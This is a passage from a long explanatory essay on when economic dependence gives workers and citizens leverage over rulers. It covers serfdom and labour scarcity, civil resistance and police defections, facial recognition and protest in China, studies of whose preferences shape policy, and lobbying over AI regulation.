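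These studies are better evidence of what oil money does for rulers than of what paying taxes does for taxpayers. The theory is about the share of government revenue that comes from taxes, and *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* points out that research on it has suffered from poor data. Oil money makes taxes less necessary, but it also pays for patronage and police. These effects would be just as hard to separate in a state that lived on the profits of AI companies.

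### Scarce workers

A landlord who is short of workers can pay them more or stop them from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. If land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and keep the whole crop. To hire him, a landowner would have to pay him just as much, which would leave nothing for the landowner. The landowner must therefore do his own farming or get the state to bar peasants from leaving the estate.

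Domar had Russia in mind. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries its conquests opened up new land to the south and east, and peasants left the old estates. The state relied on a cavalry of landowners who could not serve without peasants to support them. Because the landowners needed them so badly, the peasants lost their freedom. The state restricted their right to move, and in 1649 a new law code abolished the time limit for recovering runaways.

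In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky published a model of when labor scarcity leads to coercion and when it leads to better pay. The employer decides how much effort to ask for and how much to spend on coercion, such as guards who catch runaways. Coercion makes leaving less attractive, so the worker will accept less pay. A shortage of workers raises the value of what each one produces, which gives the employer a reason to demand more effort and use more coercion. But the shortage may also improve what workers can get elsewhere. Effort then costs the employer more, so he asks for less of it and gains less from coercion.

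A simplified example shows how these two effects compete. A lord decides how many days a month a peasant will work for him. The first day is worth about 10 units to the lord, and each further day is worth one unit less than the one before. The lord must pay the peasant what the peasant could earn elsewhere, which is 6 units a day. The lord can reduce that amount by g units by spending g × g units on guards.

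1. The lord adds days until the last one is worth no more than the daily pay, 6 − g. This gives 10 − (6 − g), or 4 + g, days.
2. Raising g slightly saves him that amount on every day worked, while the cost of guards rises at a rate of 2g. He therefore stops when the number of days equals 2g.
3. Both conditions hold when g is 4. The peasant works 8 days for 2 units a day. Without coercion he would have worked 4 days for 6 units a day.

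The same steps give the other rows below.

| Situation | Value of first day | Earnings elsewhere | Cut through coercion | Pay per day | Days worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Shortage, few places to go | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Shortage, many places to go | 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The shortage makes the peasant's work worth 2 units a day more in both cases. Where he has few places to go, what he could earn elsewhere rises by only 1 unit, and he ends up working two more days a month for the same daily pay. Where it rises by 3 units, coercion falls and his pay triples. His pay also depends on the cost of coercion. If guards had cost twice as much before the shortage, the lord would have cut pay by only 1⅓ units a day instead of 4.

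### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347 to 1351 killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. English landowners first tried coercion. A royal ordinance of 1349 and a statute of 1351 ordered workers to accept pre-plague wages and punished those who refused to work. But landowners competed with one another for labourers and tenants, and villagers left for places that offered better terms. A century later, a labourer's wages bought perhaps twice as much as before the plague. Serfdom had almost disappeared from England by 1500.

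Further east, lords were tightening their hold by then. A Polish law of 1496 restricted the right of peasants to leave their villages. Another, in 1520, required at least one day of unpaid work a week, and many lords later demanded several. Towns may explain part of the difference. The west had more and larger towns where a runaway could find work, while many eastern towns were small or controlled by nobles. That would fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The growth of grain exports from the Baltic would fit it too, since it made forced labour more valuable to eastern lords.

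The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that peasants' ability to resist together mattered more. In much of the west, villagers had long managed common land and fought their lords over rents and services. Many villages east of the Elbe were newer, and lords had played a larger part in founding them. In Brenner's view, their inhabitants were less able to act together when lords demanded more. The effect of peasant organisation is hard to separate from the effect of towns, because the west had more of both.

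The east also may not have had the same labour shortage. Poland's main restrictions came about 150 years after the plague, and in 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues reported ancient pollen evidence that farming continued or even expanded in much of Poland after 1350, which suggests that fewer people died there. If so, the contrast with England is weaker evidence that having places to go decided the outcome. Russia is a better example of scarcity leading to serfdom, because its peasants were leaving the old estates when the state bound them to the land.

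### Black southerners after 1890

After the American Civil War, cotton and sugar planters in the South still depended heavily on Black workers, but southern states took the vote away from Black men. Mississippi began in 1890 with a new constitution that imposed a poll tax and a literacy test, and other states followed. Historians usually put the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana at about 130,000 in the mid-1890s and about 5,000 in 1900.

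Planters needed workers' labour but not their consent, and workers who could not vote were cheaper. Southern laws punished employers who hired away another employer's workers, heavily taxed labour recruiters and let the police arrest unemployed people as vagrants. If the workers had been able to vote, they might have removed the officials who enforced these laws and demanded better schools. In a 2012 study, the economist Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that disfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent.

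Sugar workers in Louisiana tried to use their leverage before they lost the vote. In 1887 thousands of them, mostly Black, went on strike during the harvest, when a delay could ruin the crop. The state sent in the militia, armed white men then killed dozens of people in Thibodaux, and the strike collapsed. The workers were organised and the planters needed them urgently, but their opponents could use violence with little risk because the state supported it and the federal government did not intervene.

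Leaving became much easier during the First World War, when northern factories lost their supply of European immigrants and began recruiting in the South. Hundreds of thousands of Black southerners moved north. Some planters raised wages or promised better schools, while some local officials arrested recruiters and stopped people from boarding trains. Those who stayed could bargain for somewhat better terms at work, but most did not regain the vote until the 1960s. Those who moved could usually vote in the North.

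### Uganda's Asian businesses

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power in Uganda the year before, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. At least 50,000 people left. Asians were about one per cent of the population but ran much of the country's trade and manufacturing and paid a large share of its taxes. The government gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters, who often sold the stock and could not replace it. Shortages spread, and industrial production fell sharply over the following years.

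Most of these families had somewhere to go, and many had British passports. But they could not take their shops, factories and sugar estates with them, and Amin wanted them gone. A threat to leave gives people little protection against a ruler who can keep what they leave behind. Bates and Lien argue that immobile assets weaken their owners' position, though here the owners themselves could leave.

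Levi's point about how much rulers value future revenue also helps to explain the decision. Suppose a business pays 10 units a year in tax, but the ruler could instead seize it and hand out goods and property worth 60. A ruler who expects to stay in power for 20 years should leave it alone, because he will collect 200 units. One who may fall within five years gets more by seizing it, particularly if the soldiers who receive it are the people most likely to overthrow him. Amin depended on his army and had himself taken power in a coup, and he ruled until 1979. Uganda needed the expelled owners throughout, but this did little to help them for about twenty years. In the 1990s Yoweri Museveni's government invited them back and returned many of their properties because it wanted their investment.

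### When dependence protects

Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what the ruler needs or make it not worth taking by force. The simplest way to do this is to leave, provided they can take what the ruler values with them. English labourers after the plague needed little organisation to raise their wages, since any one of them could look for another employer. People who cannot leave have to refuse together, because an employer can punish or replace a worker who refuses alone. Refusing together works only if coercion does the ruler more harm than good, and does so soon enough to matter to him. In Louisiana the planters got their harvest and the state bore much of the cost of the force, while in Uganda most of the damage fell on ordinary customers and later governments.

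## When does unarmed resistance move a government?

The Louisiana sugar strike collapsed because militiamen and other armed men were willing to use force against the strikers. A government that relies on force needs people to use it, clerks to pay them and railway workers to move them. The political scientist Gene Sharp argued in 1973 that rulers have only as much power as such people give them by obeying. A movement can therefore defeat a government without fighting it if enough of them stop obeying. Sharp listed 198 methods of unarmed resistance, including strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes.

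A government often depends more on the obedience of others, such as the police, than on that of the protesters. It can function for months without its students' cooperation, but perhaps not for a single night without its police. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (a 2008 article, expanded into a book in 2011), Stephan and Chenoweth argue that unarmed protesters can win over police officers and officials more easily than guerrillas can. Police and officials need not fear that the protesters will kill them if they change sides, and officers may be ashamed to shoot at people who are not shooting back. An unarmed campaign can also attract more people, because joining is physically easier and fewer people object to it morally.

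### Counting successes and failures

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled a list of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They took the unarmed campaigns from earlier research, checked them against other sources and asked experts which ones were missing. The armed campaigns came mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, though some movements, such as the African National Congress in South Africa, used both violent and nonviolent methods. They counted a campaign as successful if it had a visible effect and reached its stated goal within two years of ending.

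By this count, 53 per cent of the unarmed campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the armed ones. When governments responded with violence, the odds of full success were about six times as high for unarmed campaigns as for armed ones. But when Stephan and Chenoweth looked at unarmed campaigns separately, government violence had no clear effect on the outcome.

The most serious objection is that failed campaigns are missing from the data. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month may leave no record, whereas a guerrilla war that fails after ten years does. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the main limitation of their study. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) describes a check by Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 South American campaigns that he thought Chenoweth's list should have included. Eleven were unarmed, and only three of those had succeeded.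 Chenoweth accepted that the list had gaps but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

Only a very large number of missing failures would remove the difference between the success rates of unarmed and armed campaigns. If 53 of every 100 recorded unarmed campaigns succeeded, their rate would fall to the armed campaigns' 26 per cent only if researchers had missed another 104 failures for every 100 campaigns on the list. The armed list is also incomplete. Its threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves out revolts that an army crushed within days and, critics say, a number of successful violent revolutions.

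The statistical models in the book are much more fragile. Dworschak re-ran all eight and found that in three of them the advantage of unarmed campaigns was not statistically significant on its own, so it could easily have been chance. He then took the fullest model in which it was significant and added simulated failures, based on real campaigns that the model had left out for lack of data. Adding a single failure usually made the result insignificant.

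This is less damaging than it sounds, because the model compares campaigns of the same size, and attracting more people is supposed to be the main advantage of unarmed methods. When Dworschak stopped holding size constant, the advantage grew and held up against a larger number of added failures, but another difference between the campaigns might then have explained it. For example, a movement that already has wide support may have less reason to take up arms and a better chance of winning anyway. A small, isolated group would not necessarily do better by giving up its weapons.

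In *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, Chenoweth and Kang have since assembled a wider list of 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018, including campaigns that wanted only reforms. Each episode lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people. This list should include more of the failures, but it relies on English-language sources and still leaves out movements that ended within a week.

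### The 3.5 per cent figure

In a 2013 talk based on the original data, Chenoweth pointed out that no government on the list had survived once 3.5 per cent of the population had taken part in a campaign's largest event. Activists have since treated that figure as a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025 were among the largest in the country's history. The Harvard Kennedy School reports estimates of 2 million to 4.8 million participants, or at most about 1.4 per cent of the population.

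Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the 3.5 per cent figure as a summary of past cases and warns against treating it as a guarantee. Most successful mass unarmed movements never drew that share of the population. Those that did usually already had good organisation and leadership, which may have mattered as much as their size. The rule also has at least one clear exception. More than 6 per cent of Bahrain's population took part at the peak of the uprising that began in 2011, and the monarchy survived.

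### When the police will not shoot

An officer ordered to fire on a crowd has to guess whether the government will survive. Suppose that refusing will leave him 30 units worse off if it survives, and that obeying will leave him 10 units worse off if it falls, because its successors will punish him. If he cares about nothing else, he should refuse only if he thinks the government has more than a 75 per cent chance of falling. But if shooting at this particular crowd would leave him another 10 units worse off whether or not the government fell, perhaps because his cousin is in it, he should refuse once the chance is above 50 per cent. Each refusal makes the government more likely to fall, so refusal can spread quickly.

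In Serbia in October 2000, Slobodan Milošević was trying to stay in office after losing a presidential election. Crowds from across the country came to Belgrade, and police officers ignored an order to fire on them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the demonstrators. They may have remembered their motives as better than they were. They also had good reason to think that Milošević would lose power, and an opposition leader, Zoran Đinđić, had already persuaded the commander of a feared special police unit not to send his men in.

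Bahrain's protesters were unlikely to have relatives in the police. Most of the country's citizens were Shia Muslims, while the royal family was Sunni and recruited its security forces mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners. In March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the king. These mostly guarded important sites, while Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp in the capital. The foreign forces probably mattered most as a sign that the government would not fall, which gave any Bahraini officer with doubts a strong reason to obey. The protesters also called a general strike, but foreigners held many of the country's jobs, and employers dismissed thousands of the Bahrainis who stayed away from work.

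In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success for campaigns that faced a violent crackdown. Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful unarmed campaigns and 32 per cent of successful armed ones, but a fuller statistical test did not clearly show that unarmed methods made defection more likely. Nearly half of the successful unarmed campaigns succeeded without large-scale defections. Civilian officials may change sides even when soldiers do not, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

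Soldiers who abandon a ruler may keep power for themselves. In 2011 the Egyptian army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from mass protests and then governed the country until mid-2012. A year later it overthrew the elected president. The protesters had been able to remove Mubarak, but who governed afterward depended on the army.

### Fewer successes since 2010

Unarmed campaigns have become less successful, though the size of the decline is less certain. Harvard Magazine reports that 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find a decline from 2001 onwards. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group that Chenoweth directs, says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. The 34 per cent may include other kinds of campaign, such as those for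 independence, but this probably does not explain the whole difference between the two figures.

Some of the decline in the success rate of unarmed campaigns may come from better counting. Online news and mobile phones now capture many small failures that would have gone unrecorded in 1990, so the older data may make the 1990s look better than they were. People have also started more unarmed campaigns in the past 25 years than in the previous hundred, and some of these may have had poor prospects from the start. But armed campaigns have also become less successful, which suggests that governments have become harder to defeat by any method.

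Chenoweth attributes much of this to governments learning to control information better, treat protest as a crime and provoke violence within movements to discredit them. Chenoweth and Shay find that violence by some participants has become more common in otherwise unarmed campaigns. Chenoweth gives even more weight to a decline in defections. Rulers dismiss officers whose loyalty they doubt and train the rest to ignore appeals from the crowd. They also borrow forces from one another, as Kazakhstan did from Russia in 2022. In the example of the officer and his cousin, each measure makes refusal less attractive. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet worked out how much each one contributes.

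The latest version of the dataset from the Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project* covers 627 mass mobilisations up to 2021. It misses the 2024 protests in Bangladesh, which show that defection still happens, even if it has become less common. In August that year, the army would not enforce a curfew against protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country.

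### Strikes and quiet evasion

Movements now tend to rely on street protests alone, which Chenoweth thinks is another reason they fail. Social media can bring thousands of people into a square at short notice, but a demonstration does little to weaken a government if everyone goes back to work on Monday. Strikes and boycotts often weaken it more.

A strike has the most leverage when it stops something the rest of the economy cannot do without. British coal miners struck in early 1974, when coal produced most of the country's electricity. The government had already put much of industry on a three-day week to save fuel. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed the country and lost power, and the new government gave the miners a large pay rise. Ten years later many of the same miners went on strike again, against pit closures, and lost after a year. Margaret Thatcher's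 government had built up large stocks of coal, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, so the country could get through the winter without the strikers' coal.

Such strikes can win higher pay and occasionally bring down a government. A strike at the Kolubara mines, which fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity, helped remove Milošević. Winning a lasting political right is harder, since the government can take it back once work resumes. Shipyard workers in Gdańsk struck in 1980 and got Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which had 10 million members within months. The government imposed martial law at the end of 1981 and later banned the union. It agreed to partly free elections only in 1989, when the economy was failing and the Soviet Union was no longer prepared to send troops to save it.

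People who cannot risk a strike may still resist without being noticed. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James Scott described a rice-growing village in Malaysia where he had lived in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters had taken much of the paid harvest work from poor villagers. They seldom protested openly, but they worked slowly and stole small amounts of rice, and a few damaged machines. Villagers also under-reported their crops to avoid paying an official religious tithe. This needed no leader and little planning. Such evasion can make a tax nearly impossible to collect, and a government may quietly stop trying. The villagers' resistance did not remove the combine harvesters, however. Hidden resistance can reduce what others take from people, but it rarely gives them a say in later decisions.

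### Facial recognition and protest in China

Quiet evasion works only while the authorities cannot tell who is responsible. Crowds give people some of the same protection, which facial recognition may weaken. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure this in China. It matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition systems from 2013 to 2019. It compared unrest and purchases each quarter in each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings.

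Police bought more of these systems after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This makes it hard to tell whether the systems work. Troubled places buy more of them, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather:

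1. They used 18 measures of local weather to predict unrest. Weather alone was a poor guide, but it helped to predict where unrest would break out on days when there was already some elsewhere in China.
2. They treated this weather as a shock that the police had not caused, and compared its effect in prefectures whose police had bought many systems with its effect in those whose police had bought few.
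3. Where the police had an average number of systems, a rise of one standard deviation in this kind of weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more systems, the increase was only 0.69, or about a quarter smaller.

The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Neither cameras without facial recognition nor facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made a clear difference. This makes it less likely that the reduction occurred simply because places with more of the technology were better governed.

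The evidence is fairly weak. In the simplest version of the test, the one-quarter reduction is significant only by a lenient standard. Police who buy more facial recognition may also be better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look the same in the data. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Most of the unrest was minor. The average prefecture had 2.4 recorded events every three months, of which only 0.6 were protests, and the study cannot show whether facial recognition would stop a crowd like the one in Belgrade.

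Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This may matter as much as the effect on protest, because it leaves a government with fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order.

More recent research has focused more on how such systems operate than on how well they suppress protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including a Chinese policing platform that combines personal data from many sources and Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system. The others come from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. The paper finds some of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, such as police access to data that other agencies had collected and human checks that staff did not follow. A democracy could therefore already have much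 of what a later government would need to track its opponents. The paper does not measure the systems' effect on unrest.

None of this shows what stronger systems would do. The Chinese contracts date from 2019 or earlier, and people still had to act on what the software found. A system that could read everyone's messages and tell the police whom to visit before a protest might reduce unrest by far more than a quarter. The effect could also shrink as people learned to avoid the surveillance. Movements can use AI too, and the Nonviolent Action Lab has been studying whether it can help them find the government supporters most likely to change sides.

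## Whose preferences shape policy where everyone can vote?

In a democracy, people can get rid of a government without a strike or a revolt. If votes were the only source of influence, policy should stay close to what voters in the middle want, because two parties competing for a majority both need those voters. But voters get one choice every few years to cover hundreds of issues, while a company can lobby for a single tax break every week.

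### A test with 1,779 proposals

The best-known test of who gets their way comes from the United States. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. They needed four figures for each proposal:

1. **Average citizens.** They used answers from people in different income brackets to estimate support at the middle of the income distribution.
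2. **The affluent.** They estimated support in the same way at the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. These people stood in for the truly wealthy, whose views were not available for so many proposals.
3. **Interest groups.** They recorded which powerful lobbies and industries were for and against, giving half weight to lukewarm positions. They then added one to each side's total, took logarithms and subtracted. The first group to back a proposal adds 0.69 to its score and the eleventh only 0.09, because an extra ally matters less to a side that already has many.
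4. **The outcome.** They checked whether the change happened within four years.

They then used regression to estimate how the chance of adoption changes with one group's preferences when the other groups' preferences stay the same. A larger coefficient in the table means a stronger link.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the others | Chance of adoption, low support | Chance of adoption, high support |
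|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | about 30% | about 30% |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% | 47% |

Low support among the affluent means that one in five favour a policy, and high support means that four in five do. On these figures, average citizens had almost no influence of their own. They still often got what they wanted because affluent people tended to want the same things, which would be luck rather than power.

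Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as trade unions, mostly because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical issue. Individual groups of the two kinds had about the same influence.

The three measures together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes. Gilens and Page think imperfect measurement may be partly responsible, but other causes may matter more. American institutions also make change difficult. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a proposal, it passed only 43 per cent of the time.

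### When the affluent and the middle disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same proposals. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people took the same side on 1,594 of them, or 89.6 per cent. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 and the middle-income group on 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

This looks close to equality, but most proposals fail, and the middle was more often the side that wanted nothing to change.

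| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent, against the middle | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| The middle, against the affluent | 78 | 20 | 58 |

Affluent support seems to have helped proposals pass. Of the changes that only the affluent wanted, 37 per cent went through, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle wanted, though with so few cases that gap is barely significant. If all 185 proposals had had the same chance of passing (60 in 185), whoever wanted them, the affluent would have got their way on about 87 and the middle on about 98, the reverse of what happened.

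The affluent used their advantage to move policy left as well as right. Branham and colleagues counted 15 conservative changes that the affluent got over the objections of middle-income people, and 8 liberal ones, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

The political scientist Peter Enns had made a related argument in 2015. He argued that even where support in the two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, both tended to support the same proposals most strongly, so a government that followed only middle-income preferences would have produced much the same policies. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that people who get what they want because someone else wants it too did not cause that outcome. He also doubted that the overlap was large enough to satisfy middle-income Americans.

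Gilens is right that getting the policies you want is not the same as influencing them, as Luxembourg's vote in the EEC showed. Counting how often middle-income Americans got their way therefore cannot refute his claim, but it does show that they lost less in practice than headlines about an American "oligarchy" suggested. They would lose more if their preferences diverged further from those of the affluent.

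### Can the statistics separate them?

The regression estimates the separate influence of two groups whose views are very similar. Across the 1,779 proposals, the raw correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect step. Gilens and Page thought some of this correlation came from errors that affected both groups' estimates in the same poll, and correcting for these errors lowered it to 0.78.

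Bashir (2015) argued that even 0.78 was too high for the method to work. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and ran the same kind of regression on the data. In over 20 per cent of trials, the regression estimated the citizens' influence as essentially zero.

Gilens found a serious problem with this simulation. Bashir had kept only the roughly 5 per cent of his artificial datasets in which each group's preferences, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. Datasets chosen to resemble the real one tend to produce similar results. Bashir had also turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one in a way that shrank the coefficients he was trying to recover. When Gilens removed both steps, the citizens' estimated influence was near zero in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. He added that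 correlated preferences make estimates less precise but do not bias them.

This answers the simulation but not all of Bashir's other points. For example, Bashir notes that the data include at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and that each counts as a separate victory for the affluent. The data therefore contain fewer than 1,779 independent tests.

The newest objection concerns another method that Gilens had used in earlier work. To separate the groups, he looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. Policy then seemed to follow the affluent and ignore the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection can create the pattern by itself. Four invented proposals show how:

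| Keener group | Affluent support | Poor support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Affluent | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Poor | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| Poor | 50% | 70% | 35% |

When the four proposals are taken together, the poor appear to have no influence. The chance of adoption is 35 per cent when either 30 or 70 per cent of them are in favour, and averages 35 per cent when half are. But within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

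The four proposals in the table fit two different accounts of who has influence, and we can't determine from the table which is true. In one, only the affluent influence policy, and adoption rises from 25 to 35 to 45 per cent as their support rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent. In the other, both groups have equal influence, but proposals that the affluent favour more than the other group does are ten percentage points more likely to be adopted for some other reason, such as the backing of business lobbies.

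Enns found much the same problem in the real data. When he allowed for a general advantage of this kind, estimated responsiveness to the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and estimated responsiveness to the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He does not conclude that the two groups had equal influence, because when he simulated a country that ignored the poor completely, his corrected estimates still showed policy responding to them. He also shows that the result of the 2014 regression depends heavily on how much of the correlation in opinion one attributes to polling error, and nobody knows the true share.

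Gilens and Page may still be right that average citizens had little influence, but their data cannot establish it. The evidence about interest groups is firmer because the groups' positions were nearly unrelated to the public's, which makes it possible to estimate their influence separately. Enns treated the public as a single group and found that policy responded to it about as much as to organised interests. But that public includes the affluent, so the result does not show that poorer people had any influence.

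None of these studies measures the influence of billionaires. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of income. A donor who can pay for a whole campaign may have far more influence than two teachers, or may want different things.

### Other democracies

Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway also reported that policy follows affluent citizens more closely than poor ones. If they are right, campaign donations cannot be the whole explanation, because parties in both countries rely heavily on public funding. Another explanation may be that politicians who are well-paid graduates share affluent voters' views. But Enns lists both researchers among those who followed Gilens's approach, so Enns's objection applies to their results too.

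Another approach is to compare policy with what each class stands to gain from it. On taxes and benefits, this comparison suggests that governments in rich democracies have largely served the middle class, even as market incomes became more unequal. The rich seem to have had little influence on redistribution except when parties they supported were in government. This fits the idea that parties need the voters in the middle. These findings do not directly contradict Gilens and Page, who studied what people told pollsters they wanted, on a much wider range of issues.

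### How money turns into influence

A 2016 study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman provides strong evidence that donating to political campaigns gives people more access to members of Congress. They had a campaigning group ask 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Some requests, chosen at random, described the supporters as donors, and the rest described them only as local constituents. Members of Congress and their most senior staff attended more than three times as often when the request mentioned donations. The study did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

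It is harder to show what campaign spending buys. Candidates with more money win more often, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. Some donors may give mainly to avoid trouble. Fred McChesney, whose argument Gilens and Page mention, thought that some groups contribute because politicians threaten to harm their interests. In that case, the contributions would reflect the politician's power over the donor.

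Lobbyists also supply expertise, which busy legislators may need more than money. In 2013 the New York Times reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup made up more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen the rules on derivatives trading. Congress passed a version of the bill the following year. Citigroup influenced the wording, but Congress might have loosened the rules without it, because much of the financial industry wanted them changed.

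A company can also gain influence by threatening to invest elsewhere, or without making a threat if officials already fear that it will. In 2018 Seattle's council proposed taxing large companies a few hundred dollars per employee to pay for housing, and Amazon paused work on a new office tower. The council then passed a smaller tax. Businesses began funding a campaign to overturn it by referendum, and the council repealed it within a month of passing it.

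Seattle's mayor and a majority of the council said they wanted to avoid a long and expensive political fight, which suggests that campaign money mattered at least as much as the tower by then. Amazon put about $1.5 million into the 2019 council elections, but most of the candidates it backed lost. In 2020 the new council passed a larger tax on big employers' payrolls.

Lobbying money seems to have a smaller effect on average than the Citigroup case might suggest. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Congress and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win. Much of the money goes into preventing change, which is easier than bringing it about. In Gilens and Page's data, at least one interest group took a side on 1,357 proposed changes. Most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55 per cent of these cases and supported it in 36 per cent.

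### The politics of AI

Lawmakers are deciding how far to restrict AI, although most of its effects on work have not yet appeared. Companies that could gain from it are already well organised, while many workers who could lose from it do not yet know they are at risk.

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify what politicians said about AI and work in 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 per cent involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3 per cent. Governing parties leaned more towards adoption than opposition parties did, and the radical left most clearly supported restrictions.

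Workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, but radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in promoting AI adoption instead of treating AI as a threat to jobs. This suggests that parties do not simply pass on their voters' fears, but it does not show that technology companies influenced them. The parties may want economic growth or fear falling behind other countries, and their voters may care more about immigration. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work.

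A dispute in the United States offers better evidence of influence, though not all of it favours the industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies and investors wanted such a ban. At least one member who voted for the bill said afterwards that she had not known about the clause. State officials from both parties objected, and in July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

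This fits a suggestion by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that business does best when few people are paying attention. Public opinion may have helped the opponents once the dispute became visible. In a Gallup poll that year, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the opponents also had the easier task of defending existing laws, and state officials had their own authority to protect.

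In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them. By Dahl's test, this shows the companies' power only if Trump would not have challenged the laws without their influence. He and his advisers already opposed state regulation, so he may have done it anyway.

The AI industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports regulation. This spending is not yet evidence that the industry has influenced policy.

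The congressional elections of November 2026 will be the first since the two groups began spending. The number of winners each group backed will be weak evidence of its influence, because a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. It would be stronger evidence if members of Congress who had favoured regulation dropped it after seeing a colleague lose to a well-funded opponent.

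## What happened to peoples who could not resist?

Voters who lose an election usually keep their property and get to vote again. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures without these protections. They live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make anyone suffer for provoking them. Hume thought that common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own nothing that people wanted.

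By justice Hume mainly meant respect for property and promises. His argument has three steps.

1. Rules of justice owe all their merit to being useful. Nobody claims property in air, because there is enough for everyone, and shipwrecked people may seize whatever will save them.
2. Between rough equals the rules are useful, because each side can hurt the other and both gain from restraint.
3. People lose nothing by taking from creatures who cannot resist. Rules against doing so would be useless to them, and would never arise.

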